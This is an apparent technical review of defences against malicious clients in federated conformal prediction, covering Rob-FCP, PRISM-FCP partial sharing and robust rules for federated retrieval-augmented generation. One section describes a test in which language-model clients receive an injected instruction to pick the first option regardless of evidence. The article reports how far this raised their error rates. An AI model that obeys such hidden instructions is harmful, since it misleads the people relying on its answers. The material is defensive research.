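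Malicious clients can exploit this by not adding noise. Suppose 60 honest clients have scores spread evenly over the lowest 25 of 100 bins, and 40 malicious clients all send the same histogram, with a third of its weight in the top bin and the rest spread like the honest scores. If nobody adds noise, the suspicion scores are about 0.12 for the malicious clients and 0.04 for the honest ones, so Rob-FCP removes all the malicious clients. If the honest clients add noise at ε = 0.1, their suspicion scores rise to 0.2, while those of the malicious clients stay at about 0.12 because their histograms are still identical. The server then keeps all 40 malicious clients and discards 40 honest ones. False scores in the top bin make up 22% of the remaining pool, so at a 90% coverage target the threshold rises to the top of the range.

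In DP-FedCP, clients adjust a shared estimate of the threshold over many rounds, without using histograms, and add noise to each adjustment. In Plassier and colleagues' tests, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 to 100, while the quantity it protects never exceeds 1, so the server could hardly recognise a false adjustment by its size. The method became less robust in these tests as the noise increased, even though every client was honest.

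## Attacks on the model's training as well as its calibration

The defences so far protect only the threshold, and most of them assume that the clients have trained the model properly. In federated training, each client trains the model on its own data and sends the updated parameters to a server, which averages them. A client willing to send false scores could also send false parameters and damage the model for everyone. The preprint *PRISM-FCP* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) proposed a defence for both training and calibration. The later journal version adds tests against stronger attacks and states some claims more cautiously.

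### Wider intervals, same coverage

If the calibration scores are honest, conformal prediction keeps its target coverage even with a damaged model, because the ranking argument only requires the same fixed score function for the calibration cases and the new case. Scholten and Günnemann (2024) rely on this in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, where they replace the usual score with one that resists poisoned training data.

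The damage from a training attack is wider intervals. If a model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its 90% intervals are 3.29 wide. If an attack raises the standard deviation to 1.5, honest calibration raises the threshold from 1.64 to 2.47, which keeps coverage at 90% but widens the intervals to 4.93.

An attacker can still choose which patients go uncovered. Suppose poisoned training makes the model fail for 5% of patients, so that their scores exceed everyone else's. With a 90% coverage target, the prediction sets then cover 94.7% of the other patients and none of this group. An attacker could also train the model to fail only when an input contains a hidden trigger. Calibration data without the trigger are not exchangeable with inputs that contain it, so the coverage guarantee does not apply to those inputs.

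In a synthetic regression test, Lari and colleagues combined the same histogram filter with ten training set-ups. Coverage was 90.0% or 90.1% in every case, but the average width ranged from 0.44 to 2.04. When they protected training but removed the filter, coverage was 87.6% with falsely low scores and 100% with falsely high ones, almost the same as with no defence.

### How a worse model hides false reports

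A damaged model can also make the filter less reliable by making honest clients look less alike. In a linear model, a client's prediction error is the random noise in its data plus a term that grows with both the parameter error and the size of the client's inputs.

In Lari and colleagues' synthetic data, the variance of clients' inputs ranges from 0.2 to 1.2. If two honest clients at the ends of this range both have a noise variance of 0.015, a perfect model gives each of them about 90% of scores below 0.2. If the squared parameter errors add up to 0.1, that share drops to 71% for the client with the lower input variance and 41% for the other. The data have not changed, but the clients' histograms are now far apart, which raises the heterogeneity σ. A malicious client can then differ from the others by as much as honest clients do.

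### Sending a random part of the model

PRISM-FCP limits the damage from attacks during training through partial sharing, a technique first used to reduce communication. Each client exchanges only M of the model's D parameters at a time.

1. In each round, the server picks a few clients at random and sends each one M randomly chosen parameters. The client copies them into its own version of the model and keeps its own values for the rest.
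2. The client improves its version with a training step on its own data.
3. The client sends back M of its parameters, again chosen at random.
4. For each parameter, the server averages over the selected clients. If a client did not send that parameter, the server uses its own old value in the client's place.
5. After training, the server filters the clients by their score histograms and computes the threshold from the rest.

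In the theory, the attacker adds random noise with mean zero and variance s² to each of its D parameters in a share p of the rounds. With full sharing, the expected squared length of the noise that reaches the server is p × D × s² per round. With partial sharing, only M of the D noisy values arrive, so the expected squared length is p × M × s², or M/D times as much.

In the main synthetic test, D is 50, M is 15, s² is 0.1 and p is 0.25, so partial sharing reduces this quantity from 1.25 to 0.375. The calculation is valid only if the noise is independent of which parameters are shared.

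### Why the final error shrinks by less

Partial sharing also slows the honest clients' corrections. Suppose ten clients take part in a round and each sends 30% of its parameters. For any one parameter, about three clients send a value and the server reuses its old value for the other seven. An error in the server's model therefore shrinks to about 70% of its size after one round and 49% after two, whereas with full sharing the server replaces the value completely. Even if honest clients always send correct values, the errors left over from earlier rounds roughly double the attacker's noise in the server's model, from about 0.3 to about 0.6 times its full-sharing level.

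A small M also makes clients copy the server's errors into their own models less often, which helps. But the server receives fewer honest values, so it averages out less of the honest clients' random error.

Lari, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience in Online Federated Learning*, split the final prediction error into a part caused by the attack, a part caused by noise in the training data, and a part that no model can remove. Sending fewer parameters (a smaller M) shrinks the first part and increases the second. They found it hard to tell from the formula which effect is larger, so they ran simulations, in which sending fewer parameters reduced the error under attack.

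They also found that an attack changes the best step size, which controls how far a client moves its parameters in each training step. Without an attack, smaller steps always gave a lower final error. Under attack, honest clients taking very small steps corrected the false values too slowly, and the best step size in one test was about 0.03.

The journal version of Lari and colleagues includes a test of several sharing levels on synthetic data with a noise attack.

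| Share of parameters sent | Parameter error, relative to full sharing | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.42 | 1.62 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 1.84 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 1.95 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.04 |

Sending a fifth of the parameters reduced the error to 42% of its full-sharing level but reduced the width by only 21%. In the main synthetic test, sending 30% reduced the error to 32%, so the final error can come close to M/D in some settings.

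### From parameter error to interval width

The theory then describes how the parameter error affects the intervals and the filter. It assumes a linear model and training noise that is independent of everything else, including the choice of parameters.

A score changes by at most the length of the input times the length of the parameter error. Theorem 1 converts this into a bound on the threshold. If r is the score under the trained model and r* the score under the perfect model, the two thresholds differ by at most

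(2√(2L)/f_min) × √(average of |r − r*|),

where f_min is the lowest density of honest scores near the perfect model's threshold, and L limits how steeply their cumulative share rises there. Combining the two steps bounds the threshold error by a constant times the fourth root of the average squared parameter error. Proposition 1 doubles this bound, because an interval extends by the threshold on both sides of the prediction. Theorem 2 states the M/D reduction and inserts the final training error into the bound.

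The bound scales with the fourth root of the squared error, so if partial sharing cuts that error to 30% of its original value, the bound falls only to 74%. The actual interval width fell much further in the main test, from 1.68 to 0.91, which is 54% of the original. This fits normally distributed prediction errors, whose interval width scales with the square root of the squared error and would therefore fall to about 55%.

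Theorem 1 also assumes that the damaged threshold stays where honest scores are reasonably common. In the main test, a perfect model would have a threshold of about 0.20. Full sharing gave 0.84, almost seven standard deviations of the average noise, where a perfect model would produce practically no scores. Even partial sharing gave 0.46, so in both cases the training errors were larger than those the theorem describes.

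The link to the filter starts with Proposition 2. If Δ is the distance between the typical false histogram and the perfect model's honest one, every false histogram is at least

Δ − r_a − r_b

away from every honest one. Here r_a is the spread of the false histograms, and r_b covers sampling error and the shift that training error causes. Theorem 3, the filtering guarantee discussed earlier, needs this margin to be large enough.

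The published condition is too strict for the main test, even with a perfect model. Part of this problem is easy to fix with McDiarmid's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error. If all malicious clients report the same histogram, the required distance between honest and false histograms drops from 2.9 to 0.43, which extreme reports easily meet.

The term for training error is much looser. It grows with the square root of the number of bins and, in the main test, is about 1,100 times the length of the parameter error. That length was at least 0.048 even with partial sharing, so the bound on the shift is above 50, far more than two histograms can differ. The theorem explains why a better model should help the filter, but it gives no useful guarantee for this experiment.

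The February preprint claimed more than the journal version in two places. Its abstract states that the M/D reduction lowers error and narrows intervals, whereas the journal version states that the bounds tighten when the reduction lowers the final parameter error. The preprint's filtering theorem also used the root-mean-square training error, although the proof needs a limit that no honest client exceeds. The journal version uses the largest error.

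The preprint also adapted Rob-FCP's coverage theorem and argued that partial sharing tightens the bound. The adapted formula replaces the sketching error with the probability of a filtering mistake, which is a different quantity. With 100 bins and 1,000 scores per client, the penalty is about 12, so the bound is vacuous anyway.

### Tests on three datasets

In all three tests, 20% of the clients were malicious. They added random noise to their parameters and then sent false calibration scores. The table compares PRISM-FCP with a method that uses full sharing and the same filter.

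| Data | Clients | Share of parameters sent | Width, partial sharing | Width, full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 | 30% | 0.91 | 1.68 |
| Superconductors | 100 | 25% | 64.1 kelvin | 74.3 kelvin |
| Songs (release year) | 10 | 30% | 27.6 years | 28.9 years |

Coverage stayed close to 90%, and the intervals were 46%, 14% and 4% narrower. On the superconductor data, each further reduction in M narrowed the intervals by less. Going from full sharing to sharing 74% of the parameters narrowed them by 4.5 kelvin, and going from 49% to 25% narrowed them by 2.3 kelvin.

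In the superconductor test, each of the 100 clients received 3,000 examples from a dataset of 21,263, so an average material appears about 14 times in the federation. One client may therefore have trained on a material that another used for calibration or testing. A linear model with 81 parameters can hardly memorise individual materials, so this overlap probably has little effect.

The song test used YearPredictionMSD, a dataset of 515,345 songs, and a neural network with 210,945 parameters, which the theory does not cover. Without an attack, full sharing gave intervals 26.1 years wide. The attack widened them by 2.7 years, and partial sharing reduced that increase by 1.2 years. The standard deviation of the widths across the five runs was 3.5 to 4 years. The runs used matching random seeds, which makes the comparison more precise than these figures suggest, but Lari and colleagues do not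 report the spread of the differences.

The saving in communication is more certain. If each parameter takes four bytes, ten clients that exchange the full network in both directions for 35 rounds transfer about 590 megabytes, compared with about 177 megabytes with 30% sharing.

### Comparison with standard robust training

Robust training rules replace the server's average with an aggregate that a minority of clients can't move far. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across clients, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Krum keeps the one update that lies closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates.

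Lari and colleagues tested these rules with the same calibration filter under three training attacks. The first is the random noise from the theory. The second, ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), shifts the malicious updates by an amount within the normal variation among honest ones. In the third, sign flipping, 40% of the clients moved their parameters in the direction that increases the error. The table gives interval widths on synthetic data.

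| Training method | Share of parameters sent | Random noise | ALIE | Sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 2.04 | 0.43 | diverged |
| PRISM-FCP | 20% | 1.62 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Median | 100% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Krum | 100% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Median with partial sharing | 20% | 0.50 | not reported | not reported |

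PRISM-FCP's intervals were more than three times as wide as the median's under random noise, the attack its theory describes. Under sign-flipping, it kept training stable where plain averaging failed, but the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum did slightly better. Under ALIE, it did better than the robust rules but worse than plain averaging. The song data gave a similar result under ALIE, with intervals 26.8 years wide for half the parameters and 26.7 for all of them.

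A server with enough bandwidth would therefore resist noise better with the median. PRISM-FCP's main advantage is that it sends only a fifth of the parameters, and the last row suggests that a server can get most of both benefits. Lari and colleagues describe partial sharing as a complement to robust rules.

One result seems to support the link between training and detection. When ALIE clients also sent noisy calibration scores, coverage rose above 90% with plain averaging and with the median, but stayed at 89.9% with PRISM-FCP. PRISM-FCP's intervals were 0.51 wide, compared with 0.72 for the median.

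However, the training errors do not fit the proposed explanation. Plain averaging had the lowest parameter error of the three and PRISM-FCP the highest, yet only PRISM-FCP's filter held coverage at the target. One possible reason, which the experiment does not test, is that clients keep more of their own parameter values under partial sharing, so each model fits its client's data better and honest clients' scores are more alike.

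### Attackers who adapt to partial sharing

The M/D result compares attackers who add equally strong noise, but a Byzantine client can send anything. A client that knows the server takes only 30% of its parameters can multiply its noise by √(1/0.3) ≈ 1.8, so that the noise reaching the server has the same expected squared length as with full sharing. The client does not need to know which parameters the server will take, and PRISM-FCP does not check the size of training updates.

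A client that knows which parameters will be selected can also target them. In the song test, all clients generated the same selection from a synchronised random-number generator so that they didn't have to transmit it. Malicious clients could therefore work out the selection for every future round and agree on changes to those parameters. Lari and colleagues leave such attackers to future work and suggest using selections that an adversary cannot predict. Unpredictable selections would make planning harder, but a client must still learn which parameters to send before it sends them.

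Attackers can defeat partial sharing even without this knowledge, by adding the same constant to every parameter they send in every round. Suppose 20% of the clients add c and the honest clients' own models stay accurate. The server's value settles at the average of the values that clients send, which is 0.2c too high. Partial sharing slows the approach to this value but does not change it, because it weakens the attack and the honest corrections equally. The 2024 analysis shows that the parameters are correct on average under attack, but only because it assumes noise with mean zero.

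A small M also requires longer training. In the main synthetic test, the server picked 10 of 100 clients per round, so an honest client refreshed each parameter about every 10 rounds with full sharing and every 33 rounds with 30% sharing. That was often enough over 1,000 rounds. In the song test, each parameter was exchanged only about ten times in 35 rounds with 30% sharing. Lari and colleagues recommend sending between 30% and 50% of the parameters.

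### Votes from separately trained models

Scholten and Günnemann limit an attacker's influence without assumptions about the noise. They split the training data into separate parts, train one classifier on each, and base each answer's score on the share of classifiers that vote for it. A false training example can change only one classifier. They also prove, for individual prediction sets, how many examples an attacker could alter without adding or removing an answer.

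The method was designed for a single pool of data, but a federation could have each hospital train its own classifier and let the classifiers vote. With 21 hospitals, five dishonest ones could then change an answer's vote share by at most 5/21, or about 24 percentage points, whatever models they sent. Honest calibration would restore the coverage, as it does for any fixed score. However, each classifier would learn from only one hospital's patients, and every new case would require 21 predictions.

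Their calibration step would need to change before a federation could use it. It builds one prediction set from each part of the calibration data and keeps the answers that appear in enough of these sets. With 21 parts and a 90% target, their formula requires an answer to appear in 17 sets. If five hospitals each controlled one part and always submitted empty sets, no answer could appear in more than 16, and every final prediction set would be empty. Requiring a simple majority of 11 sets would prevent this.

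## When every client scores the same questions and may lie at prediction time

In most of the methods so far, clients help set the threshold but take no part in individual predictions. They have to take part when they hold information that the prediction needs. Suppose 16 hospitals each keep a private collection of medical documents, and a doctor asks a question whose answer could be in any of them. Each hospital searches its own documents, gives the relevant passages to a language model and scores every candidate answer. The server averages the 16 scores for each answer and keeps the answers whose average is at or below the threshold. A malicious hospital can then report false scores both during calibration and for the doctor's question.

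Dubey, Guha and Huo study this setting in *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction*, a September 2026 preprint. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents retrieved for it. Scores are again one minus the probability the model assigns to an answer, but the model now reads the client's passages first. Malicious clients include those compromised by prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in a document.

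The server does not know which clients are malicious, but before calibration it sets an upper limit, A, on how many there are. If it knew which clients were honest, it could average their scores and run ordinary split conformal prediction on the result. The rules below are designed to approximate the prediction set this would produce, called the honest-average set, as closely as possible.

### Low reports at calibration, high reports afterwards

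Suppose two of the 16 hospitals are malicious and the honest average would give a threshold of 0.5. The malicious hospitals report 0 for the right answer to every calibration question, which lowers the threshold to 14/16 of its honest value, or 0.44. They then report 1 for every answer to the new question, which adds 2/16 to each average. A true answer with an honest average of s gets 0.875s + 0.125, so it stays in the set only if s is at most 0.36. The attack therefore excludes true answers with honest averages between 0.36 and 0.5, which would otherwise have been in the set.

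Even with calibration protected and a threshold of 0.5, the same high reports on the new question would make the server drop true answers whose honest average is above 0.43. The server could ignore clients it had caught lying at calibration, but a histogram filter cannot detect a client that reports honestly during calibration and lies only at prediction time.

Liars can also enlarge the sets by reporting high scores at calibration, which raises the threshold, and low scores on the new question, which lowers every answer's average.

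Coverage is safe if the lying clients behave the same way during calibration and prediction. The score function is then the same for calibration and new questions, as it is with a badly trained model, so the ranking argument still holds. A change between the two phases breaks this argument even if no client lies. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, designed FC-RAG, an earlier method for honest clients with slow connections. They point out that the guarantee fails if the server rounds the scores for new questions but not for calibration. When they calibrated with rounded scores as well, coverage with 8-bit scores stayed within 0.3 percentage points of its full-precision value.

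### Why the clients need the same calibration questions

In the earlier methods, each client calibrates on its own data. Here the server sends the same calibration questions to every client, without the right answers, and each client scores every candidate answer. The server then looks up each client's score for the right answer.

The threshold has to suit the average of the clients' scores, whose distribution depends on whether the same questions are difficult for each client. This can't be determined from histograms of scores on separate questions. Dubey, Guha and Huo give an example with two honest clients whose scores are both uniform between 0 and 1. In one federation, both clients always report the same score u, so their average is also uniform and the threshold for 75% coverage is 0.75. In another, the second client reports 2u when u is at most 1/2 and 2 − 2u otherwise. Its scores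 are still uniform, but the average never exceeds 0.75, and the threshold for 75% coverage is 21/32, or about 0.66.

A server that sees only the two separate distributions cannot tell these federations apart. To reach the target coverage in both, it needs a threshold of at least 0.75, which covers everything in the second. In a simulation with 9,999 calibration questions and a 75% target, thresholds from separate distributions gave 75.1% coverage in the first federation and 99.7% in the second. Calibrating on shared questions gave 75.1% in both.

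Computing the threshold from the clients' separate score distributions can also make it too low. Suppose ten honest clients each report 1 for the right answer on 6% of questions and 0 on the rest, and no two report 1 on the same question. At a 90% target, the threshold is 0, since 94% of each client's scores are 0. But on 60% of questions one client reports 1, which raises the average score to 0.1, above the threshold. The server then drops the right answer on those questions, so coverage is only 40%.

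Dubey, Guha and Huo's main objection to FC-RAG is that the version they cite calibrates each client on its own questions and assumes that the resulting summaries approximate the threshold for the average.

### Three rules for keeping an answer

If at most A of the K clients are malicious, at least K − A are honest. The server cannot identify the honest clients, but it can consider every group of at least K − A clients. The three rules differ in how consistently they use these groups. Each uses the usual threshold rank r = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ for n calibration questions.

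- **Deletion.** For each calibration question, the server drops the A smallest reports for the right answer and averages the rest. The threshold is the r-th smallest of these averages. For a new question, the server drops the A largest reports for each candidate, averages the rest, and keeps the candidate if this average is at or below the threshold.
- **Joint threshold.** The server computes a separate threshold for every possible honest group from that group's average calibration scores, and uses the largest. It treats the new question as in deletion.
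- **Fixed set.** The server again computes a threshold for every possible honest group, but compares it only with the same group's average on the new question. It keeps a candidate if at least one group's average is at or below that group's own threshold.

Suppose the server asks 16 clients "Which dry material conducts electricity: copper, wood, glass, or rubber?" and allows for two liars. With nine calibration questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the nine average scores. Clients 1 and 2 reported 0.8 for the right answer to every calibration question, and the other 14 reported 0. The table shows the clients' reports on the new question.

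| Candidate | Clients 1 and 2 | Clients 3 to 16 | Average after dropping the two largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wood | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Glass | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rubber | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under deletion, the server drops two of the zeros from each calibration question, so the threshold is (0.8 + 0.8)/14 = 0.114. Copper and wood are both below it. The joint threshold is also 0.114, because the group with the largest threshold contains clients 1 and 2.

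The fixed-set rule removes wood. Every client's report for wood is 0.1 higher than its calibration reports, so every group's average for wood is 0.1 above that group's threshold. Deletion and the joint threshold keep wood only because they use clients 1 and 2 to raise the threshold and then leave them out when averaging the scores for wood. The server assumes that no client is honest in one phase and malicious in the other, so no possible honest group could produce this combination. Copper stays because clients 3 to 16, as a group, have an average score of 0 for copper and a threshold of 0.

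Deletion can also be looser than the joint threshold, because it may leave out different clients for different calibration questions. Suppose three clients report 0, 1 and 1 on one question and 1, 0 and 1 on another, the server allows for one liar, and the threshold is the smaller of the two average scores. Deletion drops the first client's 0 on one question and the second client's 0 on the other, which gives a threshold of 1. If the same clients must be used for both questions, and at least two are included, the highest possible threshold is 2/3, from all three clients.

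The fixed-set rule needs more computation. With 16 clients and A = 2, there are 137 possible groups: all the clients, the 16 groups that leave one out and the 120 that leave two out. With 64 clients, there are 43,745 groups for A = 3 and about 83 million for A = 6. With 137 groups, a laptop processor took about 6 milliseconds to answer 667 questions, not counting the time to run the language models. For larger values of A, Dubey, Guha and Huo recommend deletion, which only has to sort the reports.

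All three rules use the same reports, so they require the same amount of communication. With 499 calibration questions, four candidates and 8 bits per score, each client sends about 2 kilobytes to calibrate. Rounding to 8 bits changes a score by at most 0.002, so the server adds 0.004 to every threshold to allow for rounding in both phases.

### Why the guarantee holds

The coverage proof uses only the honest clients' scores. Their average is a fixed score function, so if the questions are exchangeable, the usual ranking argument shows that the true answer's honest average is at or below the honest threshold with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the group of honest clients supports the true answer in both phases. The fixed-set rule checks this group along with all the others, so it keeps the true answer.

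The other two rules keep every answer that the fixed-set rule keeps, so their coverage is at least as high. This argument does not use the liars' reports, so the guarantee holds even if the liars coordinate, see every honest report and change strategy between the phases. It holds for any finite number of calibration questions.

Coverage holds whenever A is below K and at most A clients are malicious, even if most clients are malicious. An honest majority matters for the size of the sets, because if half of the clients can be malicious, they can pass as the honest group and make the server keep any answer they choose.

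The size of the set also depends on the range of the scores. With 16 clients, A = 2 and scores between 0 and 1, every extra answer has an honest average at most 0.294 above the honest threshold. Liars can add up to 2/14 to this gap in each phase, and rounding adds the rest. At A = 6 the corresponding limit exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. If the scores had no upper limit, a single liar could bring every answer into the set by reporting an enormous number at calibration, because some group that includes the liar would have an enormous threshold.

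Dubey, Guha and Huo also prove that the fixed-set rule gives the smallest sets of any rule that never drops an answer the honest-average set might contain. When a group that could be the honest one supports an answer, the server would have received the same reports if that group were the honest one. A server that has only the reports, the value of A and the rounding limits can't rule this out, so it has to keep the answer.

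This result does not show that the fixed-set rule gives the smallest sets of any rule with 90% coverage. Coverage is an average over questions, so a rule may drop some answers that the honest clients support and still reach 90%. A server that knew how honest scores should vary from question to question might also rule out some groups.

### Voting as an alternative

Dubey, Guha and Huo compare their rules with one that does not use averages. For each candidate, the server ranks each client's score among that client's calibration scores and computes a p-value, roughly the share of calibration scores at least as high. A small p-value means the candidate is unusually implausible according to that client's scores. With 16 clients, A = 2 and a 90% target, the server keeps a candidate if at least 12 clients' p-values exceed 0.021.

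The true answer is removed only if at least five clients give it a p-value of 0.021 or less, and at least three of those clients must be honest. Each honest client does so with probability at most 0.0214, so on average at most 0.3 of the 14 honest clients do. The probability that three or more do is therefore at most 0.3/3 = 0.1, even if the honest clients tend to make the same mistakes.

The same counting applies to majority votes. In *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, Gasparin and Ramdas (2024) take several prediction sets that each have coverage 1 − α and keep the answers that appear in more than half of them. Coverage is then at least 1 − 2α, because in the worst case half the sets omit the true answer together on a fraction 2α of the questions. Their result does not cover lying clients, but it extends easily. If two of 16 clients may lie, the true answer loses the vote only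 if at least six of the 14 honest sets omit it. This has probability at most 14α/6, so each client would need a coverage target of about 95.7% for the vote to guarantee 90%.

### When clients fail at random

The guarantee assumes that A is large enough. If clients fail at random, the server can allow for the chance that it is not. Coverage is then at least

(1 − α) × (1 − ε),

where ε is the probability that more than A clients fail. Suppose each of 16 clients fails independently with probability 5%. The probability that more than two fail is 4.3%, so with A = 2 and a 90% target the guarantee drops to 86.1%. With A = 3 the probability is 0.7%, and the guarantee is 89.4%.

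The failures must happen before calibration and must not depend on the calibration scores in a way that breaks exchangeability. The formula does not require the failures to be independent, but independence makes ε easy to calculate. Independence would be a poor assumption if one faulty software update could affect every hospital at once.

### Simulated attacks

In the main simulation, 16 clients scored four candidates per question, two clients were malicious, and the server set A = 2. The simulation used 499 calibration questions, and the results are averages over 500 repeats with 5,000 test questions each. The table gives coverage and average set size for a 90% target.

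| Malicious reports (calibration, then new question) | Honest average | Fixed set | Joint threshold | Deletion | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest, highest | 90.0% / 0.96 | 94.1% / 1.05 | 97.8% / 1.24 | 98.3% / 1.30 | 90.1% / 0.96 |
| Lowest, highest | 90.0% / 0.96 | 90.5% / 0.97 | 90.5% / 0.97 | 90.5% / 0.97 | 57.7% / 0.58 |
| Highest, lowest | 90.0% / 0.96 | 99.7% / 1.84 | 99.8% / 2.00 | 99.9% / 2.13 | 99.1% / 1.44 |

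The plain average failed when the lying clients switched from low to high reports, but this attack had almost no effect on the three rules. Dropping the two smallest reports at calibration and the two largest on the new question removes exactly the lying clients' reports, which leaves the honest average plus a small allowance for rounding. Where the average set size is below one answer, some sets were empty.

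The fixed-set rule has the clearest advantage when liars always report the highest score. Any group that includes them then has a higher threshold but also a higher average on the new question, and the two effects largely cancel. The rule helps less when liars report high scores during calibration and low ones at prediction time, because a group that includes them then has a higher threshold and a lower average. In that case the p-value rule gave smaller sets, with 1.49 answers on average, but it gave larger sets in the other two cases.

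Common robust averages did not reliably restore coverage. Under the low-then-high attack, coverage was 81.6% with the median of the 16 reports and 77.8% with a trimmed mean that dropped two reports at each end. Trimming both ends leaves a different mix of honest clients in each phase, because the false reports are at the bottom during calibration and at the top on the new question. Krum gave 90.2% coverage, but it has no guarantee for this use.

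Dubey, Guha and Huo conclude that a server can choose a cautious value of A without enlarging the prediction sets much. How well their evidence supports this depends on the attack. When the two liars always reported the highest score, raising A from 2 to 6 increased the fixed-set average from 1.05 to 1.24 answers and the deletion average from 1.30 to 2.28. When they reported high and then low, the fixed-set average rose from 1.84 to 3.05 out of four. Choosing too small an A can reduce coverage. With three liars and A = 2, the low-then-high attack reduced it to 77.1% under all three rules.

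### Four question-answering benchmarks

Dubey, Guha and Huo used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA (elementary science) and three medical benchmarks, MedQA-US, MedMCQA and MMLU-Med. They divided the reference texts (science facts or medical textbook passages) among 16 clients, at random or by topic or source. Each client retrieved four passages from its own share for every question.

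When two lying clients always reported the highest score, the fixed-set rule covered 91.6% to 92.8% of the right answers. It kept 3.59 to 3.67 of the four candidates on average, compared with 3.65 to 3.75 for deletion and 3.51 to 3.57 for the honest average. It removed 34% to 45% of the extra answers that deletion kept relative to the honest average.

These sets are too large to help anyone choose an answer. The clients' combined top answer was right only 24% to 28% of the time, about as often as random guessing. When the liars reported high and then low, all three rules kept all four answers on every benchmark. Under the low-then-high attack, the plain average's coverage was between 54.6% and 60.9%.

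The benchmarks also included an adaptation of Rob-FCP that uses the plain average on new questions. It produced smaller sets than the fixed-set rule in 44 of 56 tests, and its coverage stayed above 90% in the low-then-high test. GPT-2 gave each answer a probability of about a quarter, so most scores were probably near 0.75. Two reports of 1 would then raise an average by only about 0.03. The adaptation's threshold comes from individual scores and was high enough that this increase did not push coverage below 90%.

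A report of 0 is much further from 0.75, and when the liars reported 0 on the new question, the adaptation kept every answer. None of the attacks specifically targeted this method, so these tests give little evidence of its coverage against a better-informed attacker.

### Language models that obey hidden instructions

A more realistic test used 16 copies of a more capable model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as clients. Each copy answered OpenBookQA questions using its own share of the science facts. Misled copies received an injected instruction to choose the first option regardless of the evidence, which raised their error rate from 29.9% to 58.7%. The first option was correct about a quarter of the time, so a copy that always obeyed would have been wrong about 75% of the time.

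In each of 500 runs, 14 copies had a 2% chance each of being misled and two had a 50% chance, so about 1.3 copies were misled on average. The server calibrated on 333 questions. The table shows coverage and average set size for A = 2 and a 90% target. The honest average gave 90.1% coverage and a set size of 1.72 throughout.

| When the misled copies obeyed the instruction | Plain average | Fixed set | Deletion |
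|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration and new questions | 90.1% / 1.65 | 92.5% / 1.87 | 95.2% / 2.17 |
| Calibration only | 88.6% / 1.61 | 91.1% / 1.79 | 93.6% / 2.00 |
| New questions only | 91.7% / 1.81 | 93.5% / 1.99 | 95.4% / 2.20 |

Misleading the copies only at calibration lowered the plain average's coverage, even though it usually made their scores worse, raising the median score of the right answer from 0.29 to 0.69. But the threshold depends on the hardest questions, and on the hardest tenth the misled copies gave the right answer an average score of 0.66, compared with 0.93 for the others. A copy that always favours the first option is sometimes right by chance on questions the others get wrong, so the highest averages fell, which lowered the threshold.

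The loss was only 1.4 percentage points, far less than under the designed attack, and the plain average kept fewer answers than any of the three rules. For a server guarding only against occasional prompt injection, the main drawback of the guarantee would therefore be larger sets. Set size grows slowly with A under the fixed-set rule. When copies were misled in both phases, raising A from 2 to 5 increased set size from 1.87 to 2.07 answers under that rule and from 2.17 to 2.64 under deletion.

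In these runs, the probability that more than two copies were misled was 7.8%, so the random-failure formula guaranteed only 83.1% coverage for A = 2. Measured coverage was well above that because the misled copies' errors were not designed to do as much damage as possible.

Dubey, Guha and Huo also tried removing the two copies that made the most errors on 100 separate questions. This gave smaller sets, averaging 1.74 answers when copies were misled in both phases, and coverage was still 90.4%. However, in 308 of the 464 runs with at most two misled copies, this method dropped at least one answer that the honest average would have kept, which the fixed-set rule never did.

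A run counted as a failure if the shortcut dropped even one answer that the honest clients support, among 567 questions with four candidates each. The failures came from removing honest copies. The shortcut failed in all 86 runs where no copy was misled and in 222 of the 230 where one was. In the 148 runs where exactly two were misled, it removed both and never failed. Because one dropped answer was enough for a failure, these counts do not mean that the shortcut often gave poor sets. But the failures do show that a smaller set with adequate coverage can still omit answers that the honest clients support.

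Choosing A with the same test questions worked better. The server flagged copies with an error rate above 40% and raised A when it flagged more of them. In runs where A was large enough, this lost no answers, and the sets averaged 1.94 answers when copies were misled in both phases.

### Where the method does not apply

All three rules need a finite list of candidate answers that every client can score. They suit multiple-choice questions or a fixed list of diagnoses, but Dubey, Guha and Huo leave open-ended text to future work. Every client must also run a search and score the candidates for each new question, so 16 hospitals would run 16 searches and produce 16 sets of scores per question.

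The clients and their systems have to stay the same after calibration. If a hospital changes its model, prompt or document collection, its old calibration scores no longer represent its new scores, and the server has to calibrate again. The proof does not cover clients that join later or one attacker who registers as several clients. The main guarantee also assumes that every honest client responds, because the server replaces a missing response with a preset value, which then acts as a false report.

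Someone also has to supply calibration questions with correct answers. The guarantee does not apply if an attacker corrupts those questions or plants false documents in the collection of a client that the server counts as honest. It can also fail if the kind of question people ask changes. In a simulated test where true answers became harder to recognise after calibration, coverage fell below 90% under all three rules even though no client was malicious.

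Sharing the questions can be a problem, especially for hospitals. Every client sees all the calibration questions and every new one, so a question about a patient would reach all 16 hospitals. The server also needs each client's individual scores, which ordinary secure aggregation hides. Dubey, Guha and Huo mention consent or secure computing as possible remedies but do not analyse them.

Related work addresses some of these problems, but not in combination with lying clients. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), also by Dubey and Huo, extends FC-RAG to continuous monitoring. Its guarantee holds at any time during use, but only for honest clients. *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds privacy protection to a related guarantee that limits errors on the questions a system chooses to answer.

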